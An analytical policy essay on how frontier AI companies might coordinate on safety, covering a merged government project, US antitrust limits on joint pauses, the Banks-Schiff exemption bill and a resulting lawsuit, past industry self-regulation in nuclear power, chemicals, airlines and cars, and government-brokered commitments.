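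Aschenbrenner answers that democratic institutions already restrain governments that have nuclear weapons. But he also says that a company's leader could carry out a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would be doing most of the staff's work by then. The same would apply to a government project. Officers who refuse an illegal order can stop it only if their commanders need them to carry it out, so one of the safeguards he relies on would be weaker in the situation he fears.

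Governments may also want fewer restrictions on AI than companies do. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop limits on the use of its Claude models, Bloomberg Law reported. A company can resist such a demand in court and in public, which would be much harder for the head of a government project.

A careful design could reduce these dangers. Congress could require the project to publish its risk analyses, forbid it to lobby or invest in media companies, and let many firms sell services based on its models. Aschenbrenner suggests having the Senate confirm key officials, and notes that even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Forethought thinks such rules would be a weaker check than competition, because a company that ignores its customers loses them to a rival, while a government can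 change its policy.

A single project would also be a single point of failure. If its managers misjudged a danger, no other American developer would be working with a different method, and outsiders couldn't compare its results with anyone else's. But each separate developer adds another chance of an accident. If each of three companies has an independent 4% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one will is about 11.5%. Merging them would lower that to 4%, as long as the merged project was as careful as each company had been. The benefit shrinks if the companies would all have made the same mistake.

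The merger itself would be disruptive. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), who worked on the technical side of one such lab, thinks a determined government could always change the law, but calls these companies "fickle and temperamental beasts". Aschenbrenner allows a couple of years to tighten security and get a merged lab working. He also recalls the American atomic bomb project's bad start. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and his fellow physicist Leo Szilard thought official sluggishness had delayed the project by at least a year. A similar delay would give the United States more time for safety research, but foreign developers could use it to catch up.

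Undoing a merger would be difficult, particularly if the project had become powerful enough to resist. Even small government holdings may be hard to unwind. According to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, the US government owned stakes in 40 companies by November 2026 and had no exit strategy. That difficulty is a reason to try lighter measures first, since a government can still merge the companies if those measures fail.

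Aschenbrenner replies that a government project is coming anyway, so it should start early enough to be done well. Forethought agrees that an early start would be better if consolidation were inevitable, but doesn't think it is. Training costs may push companies out of the market, but two can survive if total revenue is more than double what it costs to train a frontier model. Regulators could also keep a leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one.

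Davidson and Hadshar call the overall effect of consolidation very uncertain, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, partly because they believe governments could regulate the worst of the racing between Western companies. If the lighter measures don't work, that part of their case against merging fails.

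## Making safety agreements between competitors legal

After a merger, one management could order every team to stop. Separate companies could get much the same result by agreeing to stop together, but American antitrust law forbids many agreements of that kind. Legal protection can make these agreements easier, and it ranges from an official's assurance about a single plan to an act of Congress. How much protection the companies need depends on what they want to agree to.

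### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between companies by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. In these cases a plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement, and the companies can't defend it by explaining their reasons.

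In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an output restriction, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell something. But courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to an output restriction if they have little experience with that type of agreement, or if competitors must cooperate for the product to exist at all. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the size of the field. A safety pause might be unusual enough to qualify for the rule of reason.

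AI companies would have trouble using safety to defend an agreement that limits competition between them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend the ban by claiming that competition was too dangerous in their profession.

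The argument for pausing AI is uncomfortably similar, because it also holds that competition makes the product unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have dealt with the companies. The companies could also argue that cooperation improves their products, which courts do count as a benefit. That argument would work better for shared safety tests than for a pause, which leaves customers with nothing new to buy.

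The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases over an agreement between competitors, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and customers can sue too, and customers who win collect three times their losses, known as treble damages. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and prove that a six-month pause made their subscriptions worth 10% less. Their loss is $120 million, so the companies would owe them $360 million. A federal official who approved of the pause could decline to prosecute, but couldn't stop anyone else from suing.

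Most other cooperation on safety carries much less legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects that testing each other's models, sharing accident reports and doing joint research would probably survive the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The danger is that companies exchange commercial secrets, such as planned prices and release dates, or learn them by examining an unreleased model.

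Companies with good intentions could also break the law by accident. If two of them set a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research, that would be price fixing. If one agreed to serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work, they would be dividing the market.

### The legal risk of a joint pause

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for pausing AI development when a model turns out to be dangerous. Felstead uses it to show how the legal risk depends on the details. The scheme has five steps:

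1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developers analyze the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume once they have met set safety thresholds.

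Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get companies to follow these steps. The least formal relies on public pressure, and each company decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little legal risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement and a company acting alone hasn't made one. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs can't establish a conspiracy just by showing that competitors behaved alike. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions, for instance, is a policy it adopted by itself. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this version could work if the companies saw each other stop quickly enough.

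In another version, each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. The auditor tests everyone's models, and if one company's model fails, the auditor tells the other companies to pause too. The companies have no contract with each other, which helps their legal position somewhat. But one company's failed test still restricts what the others can sell, and courts have sometimes found a single conspiracy behind separate contracts with a common partner. Felstead thinks the companies would have a reasonable argument for applying the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests were objective and left nobody any discretion.

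The riskiest version is a formal contract in which the developers commit to commissioning the tests, notifying each other of failures and pausing until they meet the thresholds. A court could call this a plain agreement to restrict output and condemn it without considering safety.

In the last version, the law requires companies to pause. A company that obeys a legal order isn't conspiring with its competitors, so the antitrust problem disappears.

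A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it, notify and inspect each other, and punish anyone who breaks it. Felstead points out that these features also prove the existence and terms of an agreement. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. A document with those terms would reassure the other companies, but a plaintiff's lawyer would also want it as evidence. A vaguer understanding is easier to deny in court, but it gives each company less reason to believe that the others have stopped.

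### How much the fear of lawsuits prevents

According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, fear of antitrust law is a central reason AI developers don't cooperate more. Its main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole, who runs the AI safety industry body Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

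This is fairly good evidence, because the companies would all gain by stopping distillation and so had a reason to cooperate. Much of the other evidence is weaker, consisting of off-the-record remarks by employees about their lawyers' advice and public statements by companies that want clearer rules. Staff at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of an exemption bill, wrote the article. They accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation.

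They also give an example more directly related to racing. A recent executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but each would be at a disadvantage if it did so alone. The companies could solve this by agreeing to a longer review, but that agreement might be illegal.

### Five kinds of legal cover

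Policymakers could give the companies cover in at least five ways, listed here from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Kind of cover | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | None | Only by stating how officials would judge one |
| Business review letter | None | Only by stating how officials would judge one plan |
| Registered joint venture | Rule of reason, and no treble damages | Not without an amendment |
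| Defense Production Act agreement | A defense for actions within the agreement | Possibly |
| Exemption passed by Congress | A defense for companies that meet the conditions | Yes, if Congress includes it |

Agency guidelines explain how officials interpret existing law. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines for collaborations between competitors. These included "safety zones", in which the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful. One was for partners with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another was for joint research that left at least three independent rival efforts. These zones would be little use to the leading AI companies, which have too much of the market and too few rivals, so new guidelines would need a zone designed for AI safety.

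The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal, as Felstead notes. In 2026 the agencies asked the public about replacing the guidelines, and several research organizations, including RAND, urged the agencies to address AI safety. By August the agencies had issued nothing on AI, according to Just Security. Officials can write guidelines without Congress, but a later administration can withdraw them just as easily.

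In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to object to one specific plan they have submitted. The review often takes months, which would be far too slow after a model had failed a test. But companies could submit a pausing scheme before anything went wrong, and they would need a second letter only if they changed it.

Companies can also register a joint venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, which would be $120 million instead of $360 million in the subscription example. Felstead thinks the Act already covers many kinds of joint safety testing. But it doesn't cover agreements about marketing or distributing a product, so it would exclude most pauses. It also protects only people "making or performing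 a contract", so two researchers who telephone each other about a new danger may not be protected. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, as long as they are temporary, open and subject to review.

The Defense Production Act provides for voluntary agreements between companies and the government. The president must find a threat to national defense or preparedness, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would serve the purpose. Officials take part in the meetings. Companies can then use the agreement as a defense if they are sued over actions it covers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 to supply medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement on AI wouldn't have to wait for Congress, but the Act exists mainly to help the country produce more of what it needs, so opponents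 would probably challenge an agreement to produce less.

An exemption passed by Congress gives the most protection. The usual model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats. The Justice Department and the FTC had already announced in 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle to this, but companies still worried about private and state lawsuits. Just Security accepts that the 2015 law may not have changed much about what was legal. The law mainly gave companies certainty, so their lawyers no longer had to analyze every exchange. But it covers sharing information and assistance, so it is a much weaker precedent for letting competitors hold back their products.

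Legal protection in the United States would still leave companies open to antitrust cases elsewhere. The European Union has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition, and the leading AI companies all sell there.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

The most detailed proposal for an exemption is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. It would let companies share information and assistance to deal with certain AI risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, which would cover a scheme like Alaga and Schuett's.

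The bill lists six kinds of risk. In summary, they are:

- theft or use of AI by a hostile country, including through distillation, that seriously threatens national security
- help with making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
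- weak security that exposes AI to dangerous unauthorized access, or to access by a hostile country

Any law of this kind needs conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for a cartel. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused carmakers of using their cooperation on smog controls to delay them. The bill has five main conditions:

- The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. No more than an insubstantial part of what they do can have another purpose.
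- Before a joint delay, they must give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and of the restrictions they plan.
- If anyone sues, the companies must prove that they met the test of purpose and good faith.
- Companies that receive information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.
- The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

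These conditions would probably rule out a crude cartel. For example, a side deal not to hire each other's staff would fail the test of purpose because it would save the companies money without reducing any listed risk.

A sincere safety pause that also protects the leading company's position is harder to judge. The bill's test is the companies' purpose, which a court would have to infer from emails and meeting notes. The test doesn't cover whether the pause was longer than the danger required.

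The bill also has gaps. It requires notice of a pause but not approval, and sets no waiting period or end date. The notices are secret, so customers and smaller developers might not know about a pause, whereas ventures that register under the cooperative research act must accept a public notice. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as outside the exemption, but the bill's explicit ban on these applies only to sharing information. Its sponsors may have left joint delays out of the ban because an agreement to withhold a model from some customers already resembles a boycott. A court could still reject a delay that was really about prices under the purpose test.

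Congress could close most of these gaps by requiring a specific trigger, a time limit, a public summary and an outside body to decide when the danger has passed. Each extra condition would make the exemption harder to abuse, but also slower to use and less certain to protect honest companies. Even under the present version, companies could be sued. They would have a defense, but might have to go through years of expensive litigation to use it.

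The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered in June by Bob Latta, a Republican, worded the exemption almost the same way. Schiff and Banks then submitted to the annual defense bill an amendment of their own, which the *Congressional Record* (2026) printed on July 13. That amendment would have let companies exchange information to coordinate a delay. Ten days later the sponsors introduced the separate bill, which also protects the agreement to delay. They narrowed it elsewhere, for example by dropping harm to "national economic security" from the risks to infrastructure.

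The U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) had nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee. Its supporters include Google and the advocacy group Encode AI. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier that year, before further negotiations. Congress had not enacted the exemption by then.

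Passing a law might not settle the matter for long either, because the law could expire. The 2015 cybersecurity law was close to expiring in November, and a stopgap kept it in force until December 11, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend it through 2035.

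### The dispute over an exemption

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he wrote that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

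On September 18, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want treble damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that a slowdown makes AI subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, which competitors may generally do together.

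*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. If courts accepted that reasoning, executives would have a reason not to raise legal doubts in public.

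The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under the per se rule they don't need to, because good motives are no defense. They must prove an agreement, and the public statements may not be enough, because executives can all favor a slowdown without promising each other anything. Lehane's confirmation that the companies were working together is more useful to the plaintiffs, but how useful depends on what they were working on, because joint safety research is much easier to defend than a joint delay. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed them, which means estimating how good the models would otherwise have been. The case was two days old when Stan described it, and no court had ruled on these questions.

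Critics of an exemption doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. OpenAI's willingness to go ahead without an exemption gives this suspicion some support, because it means the lack of one can't have prevented all cooperation. But there is still some legal risk, since a lawsuit arrived within days.

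FTC Chairman Ferguson and the administration have refused calls for an exemption. In April, however, the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, a narrower form of cooperation.

Many antitrust experts also oppose an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel on whether competitors who slow or coordinate the release of AI for safety reasons need special protection. Almost none of the panelists wanted Congress to write an exemption, and most preferred to keep existing law and add agency guidance, including prompt business review letters. One panelist pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that Congress might pass rules that new technology would soon make obsolete.

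The Chamber chose the panel and did not name the respondents, so the survey can't show what antitrust experts think in general. Some respondents thought the rule of reason could already distinguish honest safety cooperation from a cartel, but one replied that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably stops agencies and courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. If that is right, guidance would be enough for joint testing but could not make a joint pause legally safe, and companies that wanted one would need legislation from Congress.

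### Why permission may not be enough

Legal protection makes it cheaper for companies to agree, but they still need a reason to. In the earlier example of two companies racing for a prize, each gets 50 if both take care and 34 if neither does, so an agreement that holds is worth 16 to each. If each expects lawsuits to cost it more than 16, they won't sign, but legal protection could make signing worthwhile.

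After signing, each company could still gain 12 by secretly taking less care. Legal cover can also help with this, but only indirectly. Courts don't generally enforce illegal contracts, so companies can't rely on the penalties in an unlawful agreement. If the agreement were legal, they could include a penalty large enough to outweigh that gain and sue anyone who refused to pay, though they would still need a way to detect cheating.

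Legal protection helps less when the companies are unequal. Suppose one company is behind, and would win 30% of the time if both took care but half the time if both rushed. Its payoff is 30 with the agreement and 34 without it, so it won't sign even if the agreement is legal and nobody can cheat. The leader's payoff is 70 with the agreement and 34 without it, so it could afford to pay its rival to join. But paying a competitor to hold back is the sort of deal antitrust law exists to prevent, and a court might well decide that the deal lacked the "exclusive purpose" that the Banks-Schiff bill requires. An American exemption also wouldn't give a Chinese developer any reason to join.

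Some companies don't take part even in existing cooperation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but SpaceXAI doesn't. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI company to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would pause too, which an antitrust exemption alone would not have removed.

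## When competitors cooperated on safety in earlier industries

Companies in older industries have also had to decide whether to trust their rivals on safety, and a few have cooperated successfully for decades. Operators of American nuclear plants inspect one another, and airlines pool records of their mistakes. Chemical manufacturers promised each other to pollute less, but the results were poor. American carmakers worked together on pollution controls until the Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay them.

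| Case | Legal basis | Who could punish a defector | Did the companies compete on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Private association, in an industry that needs federal licenses | Insurer and federal regulator | Hardly |
| Chemicals | Condition of membership in a trade association | The association, by expulsion, which it never used in the 1990s | Yes, through costs |
| Airlines | Voluntary partnership that includes the regulator | Federal regulator | On fares and routes, but little on accident data |
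| Cars | Private agreement, illegal according to the government | Nobody formally, but shared patents left little to gain | They could have, and allegedly agreed not to |

### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of what followed, Rees (1994) reports that officials remembered each American nuclear utility before the accident as an "island unto itself". The utilities learned from the accident that the worst-run plant could turn the public against every plant. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their reactors.

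The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO for its 2011 report to learn whether oil companies could copy it. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on the report. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

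INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

Besides avoiding embarrassment, nuclear plant owners had a financial reason to earn good grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They insure their own property through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considered the grades and charged well-run plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and it would probably have lost its coverage. No utility had tried leaving by 2011.

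The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but wasn't satisfied with the response. Its concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company proposed a plan for restarting, an industry panel that INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure had failed until the regulator stepped in.

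Since the 1980s American plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and by 2011 the industry had cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its earlier level. The oil spill commission thought INPO had helped, but it is hard to say how much because every utility belonged, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that some inspections lacked rigor and that INPO depended on the industry's money. The regulator also risked relying too heavily on INPO. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that monitors the government, quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

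### Chemicals: promises without penalties

American chemical companies also had to repair their reputation after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that Canadian companies had started. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

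The codes listed what companies should do but set no targets for results. A member had to reduce its waste, for example, but could choose by how much. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the program's first decade. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can penalize one another.

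*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program worked. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business, and averaged the results for each company.

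Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted more than was usual for their line of business were more likely to be members. From 1990, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members relative to other companies in their sectors, by about a ninth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement. The pattern was similar for total emissions. After allowing for size and other differences, non-members' yearly cuts became about 11 percentage points deeper once the program began, while members' became only about 2 points deeper.

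This is good evidence that members didn't clean up faster than other companies, but weaker evidence that joining made them worse. In a stricter test, which relied mostly on the few companies that joined or left, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. And the codes covered accidents and worker safety, which King and Lenox did not measure.

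Their explanation is that the program worked as a "smoke screen". A careless company could join and benefit from the association's good name without paying to clean up, because outsiders couldn't easily tell it from a careful one. Non-members couldn't hide this way, which may be why they improved more. The oil spill commission's account is more favorable and says that executives of leading firms pressed laggards at industry meetings. They may have done so, but the pressure had no visible effect on emissions. The association later replaced the codes and added a security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

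### Airlines: sharing mistakes with the regulator

Airlines compete for passengers, but a crash at one can frighten people away from all of them. In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to find dangers before they caused accidents. The team studies safety data and proposes precautions, which airlines adopt voluntarily. About ten years later the FAA added a system for pooling data across companies. By 2018 the companies using it ran 99% of American commercial airline operations, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

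In one project, the team studied an alarm that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. The pooled data showed that it sometimes went off when there was no danger, so pilots were learning to ignore it. A single airline might have dismissed its own few cases as bad luck. The team worked out the causes and proposed two changes, and reports of false alarms fell.

People report mistakes because the FAA generally doesn't punish honest ones. In 2017 a crew accidentally landed on a taxiway and told the agency. Investigators learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have misled the next crew too. The FAA still takes legal action over reckless behavior. Inspectors may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't considered a danger that the team identified, and the agency can take away an airline's right to fly.

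The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits the team's work, new aircraft, regulations and other activities, but doesn't separate their effects. Nearly the whole industry took part, so there is no good comparison group here either. The false alarms are better evidence than the 83% because they connect a particular change to its result.

### Cars: an agreement to go slowly

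The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices that reduce exhaust fumes. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming that they had colluded since 1953 to delay the devices. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, written that month, describes the main example, a part invented by General Motors that cost buyers $5 to $10 and fed unburned gasoline back into the engine. Every company installed it starting with the 1963 models, but the government said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait.

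The government also said that executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. According to the suit, the carmakers eventually did so only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. A carmaker that moved first would have shown regulators what was possible, and they could then have required it of every carmaker. The carmakers also shared their patents on these devices, so an inventor could not keep an advantage for long.

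The carmakers denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) records that the companies settled but refused to admit liability. The suit asked for no damages. The settlement at first stopped the companies from sharing any confidential emissions technology, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) later allowed lawful joint research but still banned any agreement about when to install a device.

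If the accusations were true, the carmakers had stopped racing, and the public breathed dirtier air as a result. Competition would have helped in this case because the companies would have raced to introduce a safety device. An agreement between AI companies could go wrong in the same way if it slowed work on safeguards as well as on more capable models.

### How far the cases apply to AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because both could cause disasters too large for ordinary compensation. But their markets differ. Nuclear utilities mostly didn't compete for customers, so an accident at one only hurt the others, whereas an AI company may gain customers when a rival has an accident.

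Suppose two AI companies have 50 customers each, and one causes an accident that drives 20% of all customers away from AI. Each company is left with 40. If half of the careless company's remaining customers then switch to the careful one, the careful company ends up with 60, more than it had before the accident. With that much switching, an accident hurts the careful company only if it shrinks the market by more than a third, whereas any shrinkage hurts a utility whose customers can't switch.

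AI companies therefore share an interest in preventing the worst accidents, but much less interest in preventing small ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for different reasons. Companies already compete to fix frequent faults, such as chatbots that make things up, because customers prefer reliable products. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no dependable advantage, although an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. A joint scheme would do the most good and meet the least resistance if it focused on catastrophes.

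A shared interest may still not be enough to make AI companies cooperate. The same paper argues that their leaders believe the race to artificial general intelligence could decide humanity's future. Someone who believes that may risk the industry's reputation in order to win, whereas utilities had no such prize to compete for. Foreign competition also makes cooperation harder for AI companies than it was for American utilities, whose customers could not buy their electricity from China.

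Airlines are a more encouraging comparison because they cooperate even though they compete directly. But an airline reveals little of competitive value when it reports a bad landing, while an AI company that shares its test results may reveal how capable its next model is. The oil spill commission faced the same problem with drilling. A federal official warned that inspections could expose confidential technology, and ExxonMobil's chief executive pointed out that drilling methods vary and keep changing, while nuclear plants use a few known designs. AI is closer to drilling in both respects. The commission still recommended a safety institute for the oil industry, but only as a supplement to government oversight.

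AI companies have the advantage of being few in number, which King and Lenox mention as one reason INPO did better than Responsible Care. But they also point to the NRC, and no American agency licenses frontier models. SpaceXAI, for example, has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum and can go on selling its models, whereas a utility that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance.

### Telling working cooperation from a facade

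Published principles, regular meetings and a chief executive's signature are poor evidence that an agreement works, because Responsible Care had all three. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programs use outside threats to discipline members, check compliance impartially and have a forum for changing the rules. The four cases suggest some more specific signs:

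- People from outside the company check its work, and know enough to find what it has missed.
- Somebody has already punished a member. If a scheme has run for years without a penalty, either every member has behaved well or nobody is enforcing the rules.
- A company that leaves loses something it needs, such as insurance or a license.
- The rules set a level of safety to reach, and data that the industry doesn't control show members reaching it.
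- Bad news gets to a regulator. It needn't get to the public, since INPO keeps its grades private and airlines report mistakes in confidence.
- The regulator keeps its own powers. American electric utilities once offered a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

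The carmakers' case adds a test, which is whether the agreement leaves each company free to be safer than the others, and to do so sooner. An agreement among AI companies to delay a dangerous training run could pass. It would fail if it barred them from testing a model for longer than 30 days, or from introducing a new safeguard until all of them were ready.

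## Commitments brokered by government

Rival companies may each be willing to take more care, but none wants to be the only one that promises it. A government can get around this by having the companies' leaders sign the same text together. It needs no new law to do this and can act within weeks. It can also bring in companies that have stayed out of the industry's own schemes. For example, Elon Musk's AI company doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Musk signed the accord that President Trump brokered in September 2026.

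Companies have reasons to accept a government's invitation to make commitments, since refusing would attract attention and agreeing may delay stricter rules. The White House obtained the first large set of AI commitments in 2023, and the companies intended to follow them only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

### What the broker has to decide

A short guest list makes it easier to agree on demanding terms, but any company left off it can undercut the others. A long list brings in companies that the terms don't fit. Some signatories promised in 2023 to protect the weights of their models although they hardly developed any, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

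The broker also has to decide how exact the text should be. It is easier to check whether a company has published a document by a certain day than whether it has empowered its safety staff. Vague wording is easier to sign because it is harder to show that a company has broken it. Deadlines matter too, because without one a company can wait to see whether its rivals comply first.

Finally, someone has to check whether companies keep their commitments, and breaking them has to have consequences. None of the three sets of AI commitments compared here includes a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might still bring a case over a flagrant breach of a public promise, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a vague one.

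### Three sets of promises

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. O'Brien and Miller reported that the White House had already consulted several other countries about them. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

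The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company that was catching up could match its rivals' best model without the commitments applying to it. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which brought such a company's new models under the commitments.

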